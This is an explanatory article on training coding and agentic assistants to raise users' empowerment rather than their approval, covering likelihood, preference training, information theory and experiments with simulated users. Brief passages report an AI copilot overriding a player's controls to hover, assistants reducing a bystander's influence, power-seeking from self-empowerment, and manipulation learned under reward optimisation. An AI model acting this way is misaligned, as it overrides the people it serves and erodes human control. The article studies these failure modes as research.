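# Training coding and agentic assistants to empower their users

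## How coding assistants are trained, and what empowerment measures

A coding assistant is software that reads the program a person is writing and uses a language model, a statistical model of text, to propose what comes next. The proposal may be the rest of a line or several functions. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke, usually Tab, or ignores it and keeps typing. Agentic assistants carry out whole tasks, such as editing several files and running the tests, while the user steps in occasionally.

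Users often complain that coding assistants make suggestions that start well and then build the wrong thing. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) describe how an assistant offers a large block of code, the user accepts it, and the user then spends time repairing the one part that rested on a false assumption. For example, suppose a programmer is writing a script to process exam scores. The assistant correctly fills in the lines that open the file and read the scores into a list, then adds a function that averages them, but the programmer wanted to rank the students. The assistant could not have inferred this from what had been typed so far, and the programmer now has to read the block, find where it went wrong and delete from there.

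Closer imitation of human programmers would not obviously help, because the averaging function is already realistic code that solves a different problem. A clarifying question might help, but Ellis and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people and can make the exchange feel like a burden. They propose training the assistant to write the predictable part and stop at a decision point, where the user could reasonably go several ways and the choice matters to the result. Their training signal is an estimate of the user's empowerment, roughly how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The more usual signal is some form of approval from people who see the assistant's output.

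### Tokens, likelihood and fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the continuation has a probability of 0.36.

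Such products shrink quickly, so researchers usually work with the negative log likelihood, which they get by taking the logarithm of each probability, flipping its sign and adding up the results. With logarithms to base 2, the three tokens contribute about 0.15, 0.32 and 1, for a total of 1.47 bits. A low total means that the model assigns the text a high probability. Adding a token never lowers the total, so a continuation never becomes more likely by getting longer.

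In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to lower the negative log likelihood of an enormous body of text. The resulting base model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a large base model prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar.

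Fine-tuning on examples continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Each example consists of a prompt and a response, and only the response counts towards the loss. For code completion, a developer can make an example by cutting an existing program at some point. The text before the cut is the prompt, and what the programmer wrote next is the response. The developer must also decide where the response ends, which matters because the model learns from its examples when to stop as well as what to write. The Empower method of Ellis and colleagues is a form of this fine-tuning that adds a rule for choosing where each response ends.

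### Training on approval

Preference training starts from judgements of a model's outputs. Most commonly, an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Some developers collect ratings on a scale, or a thumbs up or down from users.

One way to use the comparisons is to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

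P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the first response about an 88% chance. Developers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. They then apply reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a model's better-rewarded outputs more likely. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward the high-scoring ones. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point.

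Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those from a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert writes that it is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but performs slightly worse in several comparisons.

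Both routes train the model on comparisons, which show it what to avoid as well as what to copy, whereas each example in fine-tuning shows only a response to copy. However, Lambert notes that the chosen response is only the better of those on offer, and that both may be wrong. An annotator who compares two ways of averaging exam scores can pick the cleaner one without anybody finding out that the programmer wanted a ranking. A serious effort to collect comparisons costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is one reason many developers now have a language model make them.

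In acceptance training, the editor shows suggestions to people as they work, records whether they accept or dismiss each one, and passes the outcome back as a reward. This needs no paid annotators or reward model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes one such set-up, in which pressing Tab counts as acceptance, and editing elsewhere or going ten seconds without pressing Tab counts as rejection.

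The size of the rewards determines how readily the assistant makes suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified scheme from the code editor Cursor, in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. An assistant can thus learn restraint from users' reactions as well as from an empowerment objective, although the criterion is then whether the user will press Tab. The programmer in the exam-score case pressed Tab, so the faulty block would receive the full 0.75 under this scheme.

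### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment comes from information theory and can be defined with three quantities. The exam script can illustrate all three. Suppose the programmer has read in the scores and will next type either a line that begins an average or a line that begins a ranking. The two lines lead to different programs.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. To compute it, multiply the probability of each possibility by the negative logarithm of that probability, and add up the results:

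H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the two lines are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If past habits make the average 95% likely and the ranking 5%, the entropy is 0.07 + 0.22, or about 0.29 bits. Someone who always guessed the average would be right 95% of the time, so seeing what the programmer types adds little information.

Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one thing tells you about another. It is the uncertainty about X at the start, less the uncertainty that remains once Y is known:

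I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Let X be the line the programmer types and Y the finished program. If the two possible lines are equally likely and the finished program always shows which one was typed, no uncertainty about X remains, and the mutual information between X and Y is the full 1 bit. Now suppose an overeager assistant replaces the typed line with the other one 10% of the time. Someone looking at the finished program can then be only 90% sure what the programmer typed. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the programmer's influence falls to 0.53 bits. If the assistant writes the averaging function whatever the programmer types, the influence is zero.

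Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the action, because the remaining uncertainty cannot be less than zero. At 95/5 odds, the programmer's influence is therefore at most about 0.29 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if the line can be determined with certainty from the finished program.

In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a channel is any process that turns a sent signal into a received one, perhaps with errors. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the signal could achieve, so it does not depend on the programmer's habits. The programmer who picks the average 95% of the time could pick both options equally often, so the capacity is still 1 bit. With the assistant that alters a tenth of the lines, it is 0.53 bits. Where every action has a certain result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that can be told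 apart. For example, eight menu commands give 3 bits if their effects all differ and 0 bits if they all do the same thing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also uses actions with certain results in its worked examples.

### The 2005 definition

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) studied artificial agents that adapt and evolve, and wanted to avoid designing a new measure of success for every agent and every task. They argued that more sugar gives a bacterium more options, as higher social rank does for a chimpanzee and more money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that, other things being equal, a player with more available moves tends to be better off.

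Counting the available actions would be a crude measure, since different actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the path from an agent's actions to its later perceptions as a channel, and defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

Empowerment = max I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum taken over all probability distributions p(aₜⁿ)

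An agent's empowerment at time t is the largest number of bits that its next n actions can share with its sensor reading n steps later. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing among the n-action sequences the agent could perform. Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses, and it rises with the influence the agent has and can perceive.

In a small simulation from the same paper, an agent on a grid can move up to four cells along each axis per step. Its sensor has 16 possible readings, which give the rough direction of a signal source. Close to the source, the agent can produce any of the 16 readings within four steps, so its empowerment is 4 bits. At a distance of 20 cells, it cannot reach the far side of the source in four steps, and its empowerment is at most 2.807 bits, the base-2 logarithm of seven distinguishable readings.

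Klyubin and colleagues sum up the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. The formula includes no goal, which makes the measure very general but also means that an agent can influence an outcome without getting the one it wants. If a programmer chose between two lines and the assistant always replaced the chosen line with the other, the finished program would still show which one the programmer had typed. The mutual information would remain a full bit, even though the programmer never got the program they wanted.

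### Raising another agent's empowerment

In the original definition of empowerment, an agent scores its own situation. An assistant that maximized its own empowerment would gather influence over its surroundings, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that such training would produce "a general power-seeking agent". Their objective scores the user's actions instead, which they consider enough to remove the risk. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are more cautious. They see the growing power of AI systems and the gradual loss of human control as reasons to measure power, but they do not claim that empowerment is a safe objective by itself.

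The change also makes the assistant part of the channel, which now runs from the user's actions to the future state of the work. The channel becomes noisier if the assistant overwrites the user's choices. If it types the routine lines instead, the user sooner reaches a point where their next keystroke affects the result. In the exam script, the lines that open the file are almost certain in advance, so typing them carries close to 0 bits, while the line after them carries up to 1 bit. If the assistant writes that line too and gets it wrong, the user can still delete it, but has to notice the mistake first.

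The 2005 definition needs an adjustment for this purpose because it measures the maximum possible influence of a person's actions. A programmer could type anything at any moment, so that maximum is high even in boilerplate, the standard code that hardly varies from one program to the next. Those lines are uninformative only because of the programmer's actual habits. Ellis and colleagues therefore use effective empowerment, the information that actions carry given how the person actually behaves, which is also far easier to compute.

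One position on how to train an assistant is that developers should estimate how much influence each part of the work gives the user, and teach the assistant to leave the influential parts to the user. The other is that users' approval, expressed in comparisons, ratings or accepted suggestions, should determine both what the assistant writes and where it stops.

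## The case for training on the user's empowerment

The argument for empowerment training starts from the difficulty of finding out what a user wants. Ratings and comparisons are expensive to collect. Ellis and colleagues add that a reward function may represent people's values badly, that values change over time, and that a system optimizing for them can learn to manipulate people. Inferring goals from behaviour avoids the expense of ratings, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often act against their own goals, may not know what those goals are, and have preferences that shift.

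A wrong guess causes problems because the assistant acts on it, as when it added an unwanted averaging function to the exam-score script. An assistant that writes only the lines for reading the file brings the programmer closer to an average, a ranking or a chart, without needing to know which one the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues expect such an assistant to favour broadly useful actions, because these quickly bring people to a point where they have many choices. Myers and colleagues compare this to raising a child, where a good parent equips the child to make decisions that matter rather than deciding the best outcome in advance.

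Supporters also care about who does the work. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let the person walk. Clearing the path leaves the person free to turn back or go somewhere else. Users would not necessarily approve more of a robot that clears the path, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that approval was higher for conversations with more potential to disempower the user.

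In assistance games, by contrast, the assistant tries to infer the goal. The human and the assistant share a reward that only the human knows. The assistant treats the human's actions as evidence about the reward and acts on its current estimate. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this requires a true utility function (a score for every outcome) that the assistant could in principle identify, and they cite arguments that human goals change and cannot be identified. Inference can still work with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies it at that scale to building houses in Minecraft, and participants in a human study needed significantly fewer actions to finish with the assistant's help. Ellis and colleagues regard empowerment methods as a special case of the assistance game, with the user's empowerment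 standing in for the unknown reward.

### AvE: estimating empowerment from random rollouts

AvE, short for Assistance via Empowerment, was the first method that Du and colleagues knew of to help real people by means of an empowerment objective. It relies on random rollouts. From the current state, a simulator tries out many random sequences of actions and records where each one ends. The more varied the end points, the higher the estimate of empowerment. In a small grid, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. For continuous positions, they used the variance of the end points. The assistant's reward is

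R = R_original + c × (estimated empowerment of the human)

where R_original covers matters that do not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the empowerment term.

A gridworld test by Du and colleagues shows the danger of guessing a user's goal wrongly. A simulated person was trapped among heavy blocks that only the assistant could move, and was trying to reach a goal that the assistant could not see. Du and colleagues compared the empowerment assistant with one that inferred the goal from the person's moves. With the person in the centre of the grid and two candidate goals, one of them correct, the goal-inference assistant succeeded in all 100 trials and took an average of 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. In the failed trials, it had moved a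 block onto the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took an average of 4.8 steps.

The empowerment assistant was slower than an assistant with a short, correct list of goals. How closely this comparison applies to coding assistants is debatable. A coding assistant has no list of the programs a user might want, but existing code, comments and function names reveal far more about the user's goal than a few moves on a grid.

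Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site, with a software copilot that could override the player's controls. The researchers trained two copilots, neither of which could see the site. Both earned reward for successful landings, and one also received the empowerment bonus. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. However, when the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and just hovered, because hovering keeps more positions within reach than landing does.

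### Effective empowerment as an objective

Random rollouts work poorly in complex environments, where a limited number of random sequences covers little of what could happen. They also include places the person would never choose to go. Myers and colleagues therefore use effective empowerment, which measures only the influence of the person's actual behaviour.

Effective empowerment is easy to confuse with empowerment as defined in 2005. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, only one of whom has a key, and credits that agent with more effective empowerment even if it stays inside. The example fits the 2005 definition better, because a key that the agent never uses adds nothing to its effective empowerment.

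In the setting of Myers and colleagues, a human and an assistant act in the same environment. At each step, both observe the current state s and choose an action, and the two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. The assistant can see what the human does but not what the human wants. To measure how much the human's action aᴴ matters, Myers and colleagues look at a later state s⁺, a random number of steps ahead. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead this tends to be. At γ = 0.9, it is about ten steps on average. The assistant maximizes the expected value of

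E = Σ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Each term is the mutual information between the human's action at step t and the later state, given the current state. The sum covers the whole interaction and gives later steps less weight. The assistant can therefore gain by doing something now that gives the human more influence later, such as clearing a path the human has not yet reached.

### Learning the estimate from real and random futures

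Mutual information is an average over many pairs of actions and later states. Each pair contributes

log [ P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

The numerator is the probability of reaching s⁺ after that action, and the denominator is the probability before the human's action is known. Suppose a person at a junction turns left or right equally often, and each passage leads to a different room. After a left turn, the person is certain to reach the left-hand room, compared with a 50% chance beforehand. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. If a box blocks the left passage and the person ends up in the right-hand room either way, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An assistant that moves the box raises the person's effective empowerment from 0 bits to 1.

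In a large environment, nobody knows these probabilities, so Myers and colleagues estimate the ratio by contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell real pairs from random ones. They take a batch of moments from recorded play, each paired with a state that followed it some steps later. The network has to match each moment to its real future from among all the futures in the batch, and each future to its moment. To succeed, it has to give high scores to futures that are more likely after this moment than in general. A fully trained network's score is the logarithm of that ratio, apart from a constant.

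The network computes two such scores. One uses the state and the actions of both players, which it turns into a list of numbers φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ), where aᴿ is the assistant's action. The other leaves out the human's action and uses φ′(s, aᴿ). In both cases, the score is the inner product with a third list, ψ(s⁺), which represents the future state. The assistant's reward is the difference between the scores:

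r = (φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ)) · ψ(s⁺)

Suppose the left-hand room makes up 10% of recorded states. After a left turn, the score that includes the human's action is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32, and the score without it is log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.32. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the room's overall frequency and leaves 1 bit, as before. The leftover constants do not affect which behaviour earns the most reward.

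Myers and colleagues call the method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It repeatedly records play, updates the network and improves the assistant with reinforcement learning. Nobody has to supply a goal, a rating or a model of how the human decides. Including the assistant's own action in both scores is not strictly necessary in theory, but it helped considerably, especially in the harder gridworlds.

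### From influence to reward

Influence is useful to people only if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it does. They model a human with a reward for each state, who chooses better-paying actions more often. The number β describes how strongly the human favours them, with choices becoming random as β approaches 0. Let J be the human's expected reward, averaged over all the reward functions the human might have. For γ close enough to 1,

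√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) √E

where e is about 2.718. Effective empowerment thus puts a floor under the average reward, and quadrupling the empowerment doubles the floor.

The proof starts from the fact that, over a long enough horizon, where the human started no longer matters. An action is then informative about the future only through what it reveals about the human's reward, so it cannot carry more information about the future than about the reward. The rest of the proof limits how much an action can reveal. The model human departs from random choice only when some actions lead to more reward than others, so informative actions imply that reward is available and that the human is getting some of it. The lower bound on the human's reward is smaller when β is large, because a human who responds to tiny differences in reward reveals a lot even when little is at stake.

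The theorem requires that the human can eventually reach every state and that rewards are spread evenly over the states, so that before the human acts, each state is equally likely to be the one they want. According to Myers and colleagues, the argument also works for some other distributions, but an uneven one generally needs a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. To calculate that term, a developer would need to know what people tend to want, and the method was appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

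Programmers are much more likely to want some scripts than others. Someone with a file of exam scores might want any of a few dozen analyses, but nobody wants most of the text that could fill a script. Choosing a variable's name can carry as many bits as choosing what to compute, although the programmer may care only about the computation.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) worked out a similar guarantee for a single agent with no assistant in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Three of them, including Myers, also worked on the 2024 paper. Their agent has a set of behaviours and picks the best one once it learns the reward. If rewards vary equally across states, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between its choice of behaviour and the state it ends up in, measured in natural-logarithm units. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the guarantee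 shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance and can disappear. For example, an agent that can go to any of 1,024 rooms has close to 10 bits of influence over a long horizon, but if every room gives the same reward, its choice of room doesn't affect the reward it gets.

A developer also can't use a floor to determine which of two situations is better for the user. Ji and colleagues give an example with evenly spread rewards in which an agent with two reliable destinations has more empowerment than one with three less reliable destinations, but can expect less reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment, under the older, maximum-based measure, can rise while every goal becomes unreachable.

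### Tests in two small games

Myers and colleagues tested ESR with a simulated human in two games, neither of which was a language task. The first was the two-block gridworld from AvE, to which they added versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Two other baselines, which inferred the human's goal or reward, also failed on all but the easiest version.

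The other game was Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, put ingredients into pots and prepare dishes. The simulated human was a model trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant observed the kitchen as an image. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
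| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored highest in every kitchen, 21% to 40% above the random assistant. But the other trained assistants did poorly. AvE never beat the random assistant, and reward inference beat it only in Asymmetric Advantages, by less than one point. No assistant was trained on the game's own score or on people's ratings, so these results do not show whether empowerment is a better training signal than approval.

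In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant trained on this objective learned to wait for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Filling that other pot might have finished a dish sooner, but adding to the human's pot gave the human's choice more effect.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from their simulated humans, and that people sometimes want fewer options. Their example is a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant should not obstruct that choice. A programmer who settles on one database for a project also gives up options deliberately, and an assistant that tried to keep every database option open would be a nuisance.

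The objective also covers only one person. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on a simulated user's effective empowerment in randomly generated grids that also contained a bystander. Compared with an assistant acting at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96% of the grids, so the problem is not specific to empowerment.

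This method is harder to scale to language. The human in Overcooked has only a handful of possible actions, while a programmer can type almost anything. The Overcooked assistant also learns by trial and error with a simulated partner that never gets tired, and months of practice with real programmers would bring back the expense that supporters hope to avoid. For Empower, Ellis and colleagues instead train on existing programs and set γ to 0, which removes the later steps from the sum. Myers and colleagues had found that in the gridworld, an assistant trained with γ = 0 did far worse than one trained with γ = 0.9.

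## The Empower method and its tests with simulated programmers

Empower trains the assistant without a live partner by having it reproduce parts of finished programs, which already show what somebody typed at every point. Ellis and colleagues assume that a programmer would accept a suggestion identical to what the programmer was about to type, so they need neither ratings nor a log of accepted suggestions. The method only has to determine how much of the text the assistant should learn to write before it stops.

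### Choosing where an example ends

Each program yields one training example, in four steps:

1. Cut the program at a random point, with every position equally likely. The text before the cut becomes the prompt.
2. Give that text to a language model, and read off the probability it assigns to each token that actually follows.
3. Add up the negative log likelihoods of those tokens one at a time, until the total goes over the likelihood threshold, η.
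4. Fine-tune the assistant to answer the prompt with everything before the token that took the total over the threshold.

In symbols, the response has i* tokens, where

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(ℓₙ₊₁ … ℓₙ₊ᵢ | ℓ₁ … ℓₙ) < η

Here ℓ₁ … ℓₙ is the text before the cut, and π̂ is the probability that the scoring model gives to the continuation. The condition requires the whole continuation to have a probability above 2^−η.

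Suppose the exam-score script continues after the cut with five tokens, the last of which begins the averaging function.

| Token | Probability | Running product | Running total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.48 |

Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 in their simulated tests, which requires a probability above about 0.80. The first four tokens meet this condition and the fifth does not, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the choice of analysis to the programmer. For their 18-person user study they used η = 4, which lowers the requirement to about 0.06. The training example then continues past the uncertain fifth token, so the assistant is trained to make the choice itself. The example could include a second token with a probability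 of 0.40, but not a third.

The threshold applies to the total number of bits in the stretch, so an example can end even where the next token is easy to predict. A token with a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.07 bits. At η = 0.32, a run of such tokens ends after four, even though the fifth is just as predictable. At η = 4, the run lasts for 54 tokens. If the first token after the cut has a probability below 0.80, no stretch qualifies at η = 0.32.

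Ellis and colleagues use the assistant itself, before fine-tuning, as the scoring model, and they do not show it the problem that the program solves. If it saw the problem, the model could predict much of the solution, including the steps that settle what the program does, and those steps would end up in the examples. Instead, it has to judge from the code alone whether the next line is obvious. In the tests, the assistant also sees the code so far but not the problem. Many real assistants can also read a written request, which would make more of the code predictable.

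### From effective empowerment to a threshold

Ellis and colleagues derive this rule from effective empowerment, under some assumptions. With γ set to 0, only the present step counts, and the later state is the one directly after the human's action. If the action is to type the next token, this leaves

E = I(next token; later text | text so far)

The token's entropy is an upper bound on this mutual information:

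I = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | later text, text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

In a text document, the bound is usually very close, because the later text normally contains the token. If nobody can delete anything, as in the simulated tests, the subtracted term is zero. The effective empowerment of a token then equals its entropy, regardless of what the token does to the rest of the program. The derivation therefore does not show whether the unpredictable tokens are the important ones.

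To compute the entropy exactly, a developer would need the programmer's own probabilities for every possible next token. Ellis and colleagues substitute the probabilities of a language model. They also skip the averaging over all the tokens that the programmer might have typed, and use only the one that appears in the program:

H ≈ −log₂ π̂(token typed | text so far)

This estimate comes from a single sample, so it can be far off in any one case. For the programmer who begins an average 95% of the time and a ranking 5% of the time, the entropy is 0.29 bits, but the estimate is 0.07 bits if the program contains the average and 4.32 bits if it contains the ranking. Over many programs, the mean estimate is 0.29 bits.

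The averaging works only if the model's probabilities match the programmer's. When they differ, the programmer's choices look more surprising than they are, so the estimate is too high but remains an upper bound on average. A poor scoring model will therefore tend to make the training examples too short. This is safer than making them too long, because the assistant is supposed to stay out of the user's decisions.

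Relying on one sample can also teach the assistant to make a choice for the user when one option is popular. Suppose that 85% of programs continue with an average and 15% with a ranking. The entropy is 0.61 bits, almost twice the lower threshold of η = 0.32, but a program that contains the average adds only 0.23 bits to the running total. If the tokens before it have used up little of the budget, most of the examples include the average, and the assistant learns to write it. A user who wanted the ranking then gets the same unwanted function as before. At this threshold, the assistant reliably learns to leave a choice to the user only when every option has a probability below 80%.

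The negative log likelihoods of the tokens in a stretch add up to a one-sample estimate of the stretch's entropy. A low total means that the programmer would have had little influence by typing the stretch, so the assistant may as well type it. Empower does not measure how much influence the programmer has afterwards, whereas the assistants that learned to play Overcooked earned their reward for increasing it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that effective empowerment guarantees people some reward, but the proof holds only for γ close to 1, so it doesn't apply to Empower.

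### Training on programs that a model wrote

Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 unique problems from a public collection of Python submissions to Codeforces, a website for programming contests. They had a language model write one new solution to each problem and kept the solutions whether or not they passed the tests. They held back a fifth of the data and made a single training pass over the remaining 3,300 or so examples, which is a small amount of training.

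Ellis and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says the method requires only examples of "human-written text". The algorithm would work on such text, but in these experiments a model stood in for the human. People's code is less uniform and probably harder for a language model to predict, in which case the same threshold would produce shorter examples.

In the main experiment, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B both wrote the solutions and played the programmer in the tests. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did both in a second experiment. The assistants were therefore trained on the work of the same simulated programmer they later helped. A company that trained one assistant for all its customers couldn't do this, but it could come close by training an assistant on a single customer's past code.

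Ellis and colleagues used three smaller models as assistants: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They compared the Empower-trained version of each model with several other versions.

- **SFT-10 and SFT-20** learned from the same programs, but every training example ended after 10 or 20 tokens. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
- **SFT-RAND** learned from examples with a random length between 1 and 30 tokens.
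- **Base** was the model without any extra training.
- **Base-10** was the same untrained model with its suggestions cut off after 10 tokens.

The most informative comparison is with the SFT assistants, because they differ from Empower only in where the training examples end. If Empower does better, the improvement comes from its rule for stopping. None of the assistants learned from ratings, comparisons or accepted suggestions, so the simulation can't show whether Empower works better than training on approval.

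### The simulated programmer

In each round, the assistant sees the code written so far and proposes a continuation. The simulated programmer, which knows the problem, sees the suggestion and a comparison of the old and new code. It writes whether the suggestion helps or introduces a bug, then chooses to accept, reject or finish. Unless it finishes, it adds up to 10 tokens of its own and the next round begins. Each problem lasts at most 50 rounds, so the simulated programmer can type at most 500 tokens.

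Ellis and colleagues instruct the simulated programmer to accept any suggestion that contains no bug and either helps solve the problem or improves the code, even if the suggestion is short or minor. These instructions make it accept more suggestions than most people would, since a person may dismiss a harmless suggestion that isn't worth reading.

The simulated programmer also cannot change existing code, so any block it accepts stays, even if it contains a false assumption. In the exam-score case, a person would lose some time deleting the averaging function, but the simulated programmer would have to work around it or fail. Overlong suggestions therefore do more harm in these tests than in an ordinary editor, so the tests favour an assistant that stops early.

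The test problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems that is regularly extended so that researchers can test models on problems too recent to have been in the training data. Ellis and colleagues report using 554 problems from release 6 but don't explain how they chose them. EvalScope's *live code bench*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, gives a total of 1,055 problems for the latest release. According to systems-analysis.ru, release 6 is cumulative and goes back to May 2023, so using only that release would not by itself exclude old problems. Ellis and colleagues' standard errors are also about the size one would expect from 450 problems, so the real number may be lower than 554. The comparison between assistants doesn't depend on this, provided that they all faced the same problems.

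### Counting the reading as well as the writing

The main score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the finished program passes every test. Ellis and colleagues also report the acceptance rate, but they point out that both scores can be misleading. A programmer may accept a suggestion that looks good but contains a bug. An assistant can also have a high pass@1 when the programmer rejects nearly all of its suggestions and solves the problems alone.

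They therefore introduce the discounted pass rate, which takes the programmer's effort into account. A program that fails a test scores 0. A program that passes scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

The tokens read are those the assistant suggested, and the tokens written are those the programmer typed. Writing a token counts as much as reading five, because Ellis and colleagues consider writing code harder than checking it. The discounted pass rate is the average over all problems.

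For example, a programmer who reads 600 suggested tokens and types 200 gets an exponent of 60 + 100 = 160 and a score of 0.85. With an assistant that produces much longer suggestions, the same programmer might read 2,000 tokens and type only 100. The exponent is then 200 + 50 = 250, and the score falls to 0.78 even though the programmer types half as much.

The discount is mild. A programmer who types the maximum of 500 tokens without help still keeps 78% of the credit for a correct program. Solving one more problem therefore raises the score much more than saving effort on the others, and the ranking of the assistants by discounted pass rate mostly follows their ranking by pass@1. The researchers chose the constants themselves and did not measure how long people take to read or write code.

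### Results with two programmers

The first table shows the results with Gemma as the simulated programmer. Each cell gives pass@1, followed by the acceptance rate.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% / 67.0% | 17.8% / 63.0% | 17.0% / 65.9% |
| SFT-20 | 7.0% / 23.1% | 8.6% / 29.9% | 8.8% / 38.1% |
| SFT-10 | 6.2% / 26.8% | 10.1% / 36.7% | 10.1% / 46.1% |
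| Base-10 | 6.4% / 64.9% | 9.0% / 58.2% | 6.2% / 53.0% |
| Base | 6.4% / 38.3% | 9.2% / 40.0% | 8.6% / 31.2% |

Empower did best on both measures with all three assistants. Gemma solved 17.6% of the problems with the Empower-trained Llama assistant, two and a half times as many as with the next best version, SFT-20. With the two Empower-trained Qwen assistants, it solved about 70% to 75% more problems than with the next best version, SFT-10. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points, so these gaps of 7 to 11 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

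The picture is less uniform with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 28.2% / 31.7% | 21.8% / 48.8% | 24.9% / 45.9% |
| SFT-20 | 9.7% / 16.5% | 16.7% / 19.2% | 14.5% / 18.8% |
| SFT-10 | 10.4% / 25.7% | 15.2% / 29.9% | 16.5% / 29.2% |
| SFT-RAND | 11.2% / 18.4% | 15.6% / 20.1% | 14.5% / 22.6% |
| Base-10 | 15.6% / 53.7% | 19.8% / 59.2% | 17.4% / 59.7% |
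| Base | 17.0% / 29.7% | 18.3% / 35.1% | 16.1% / 29.9% |

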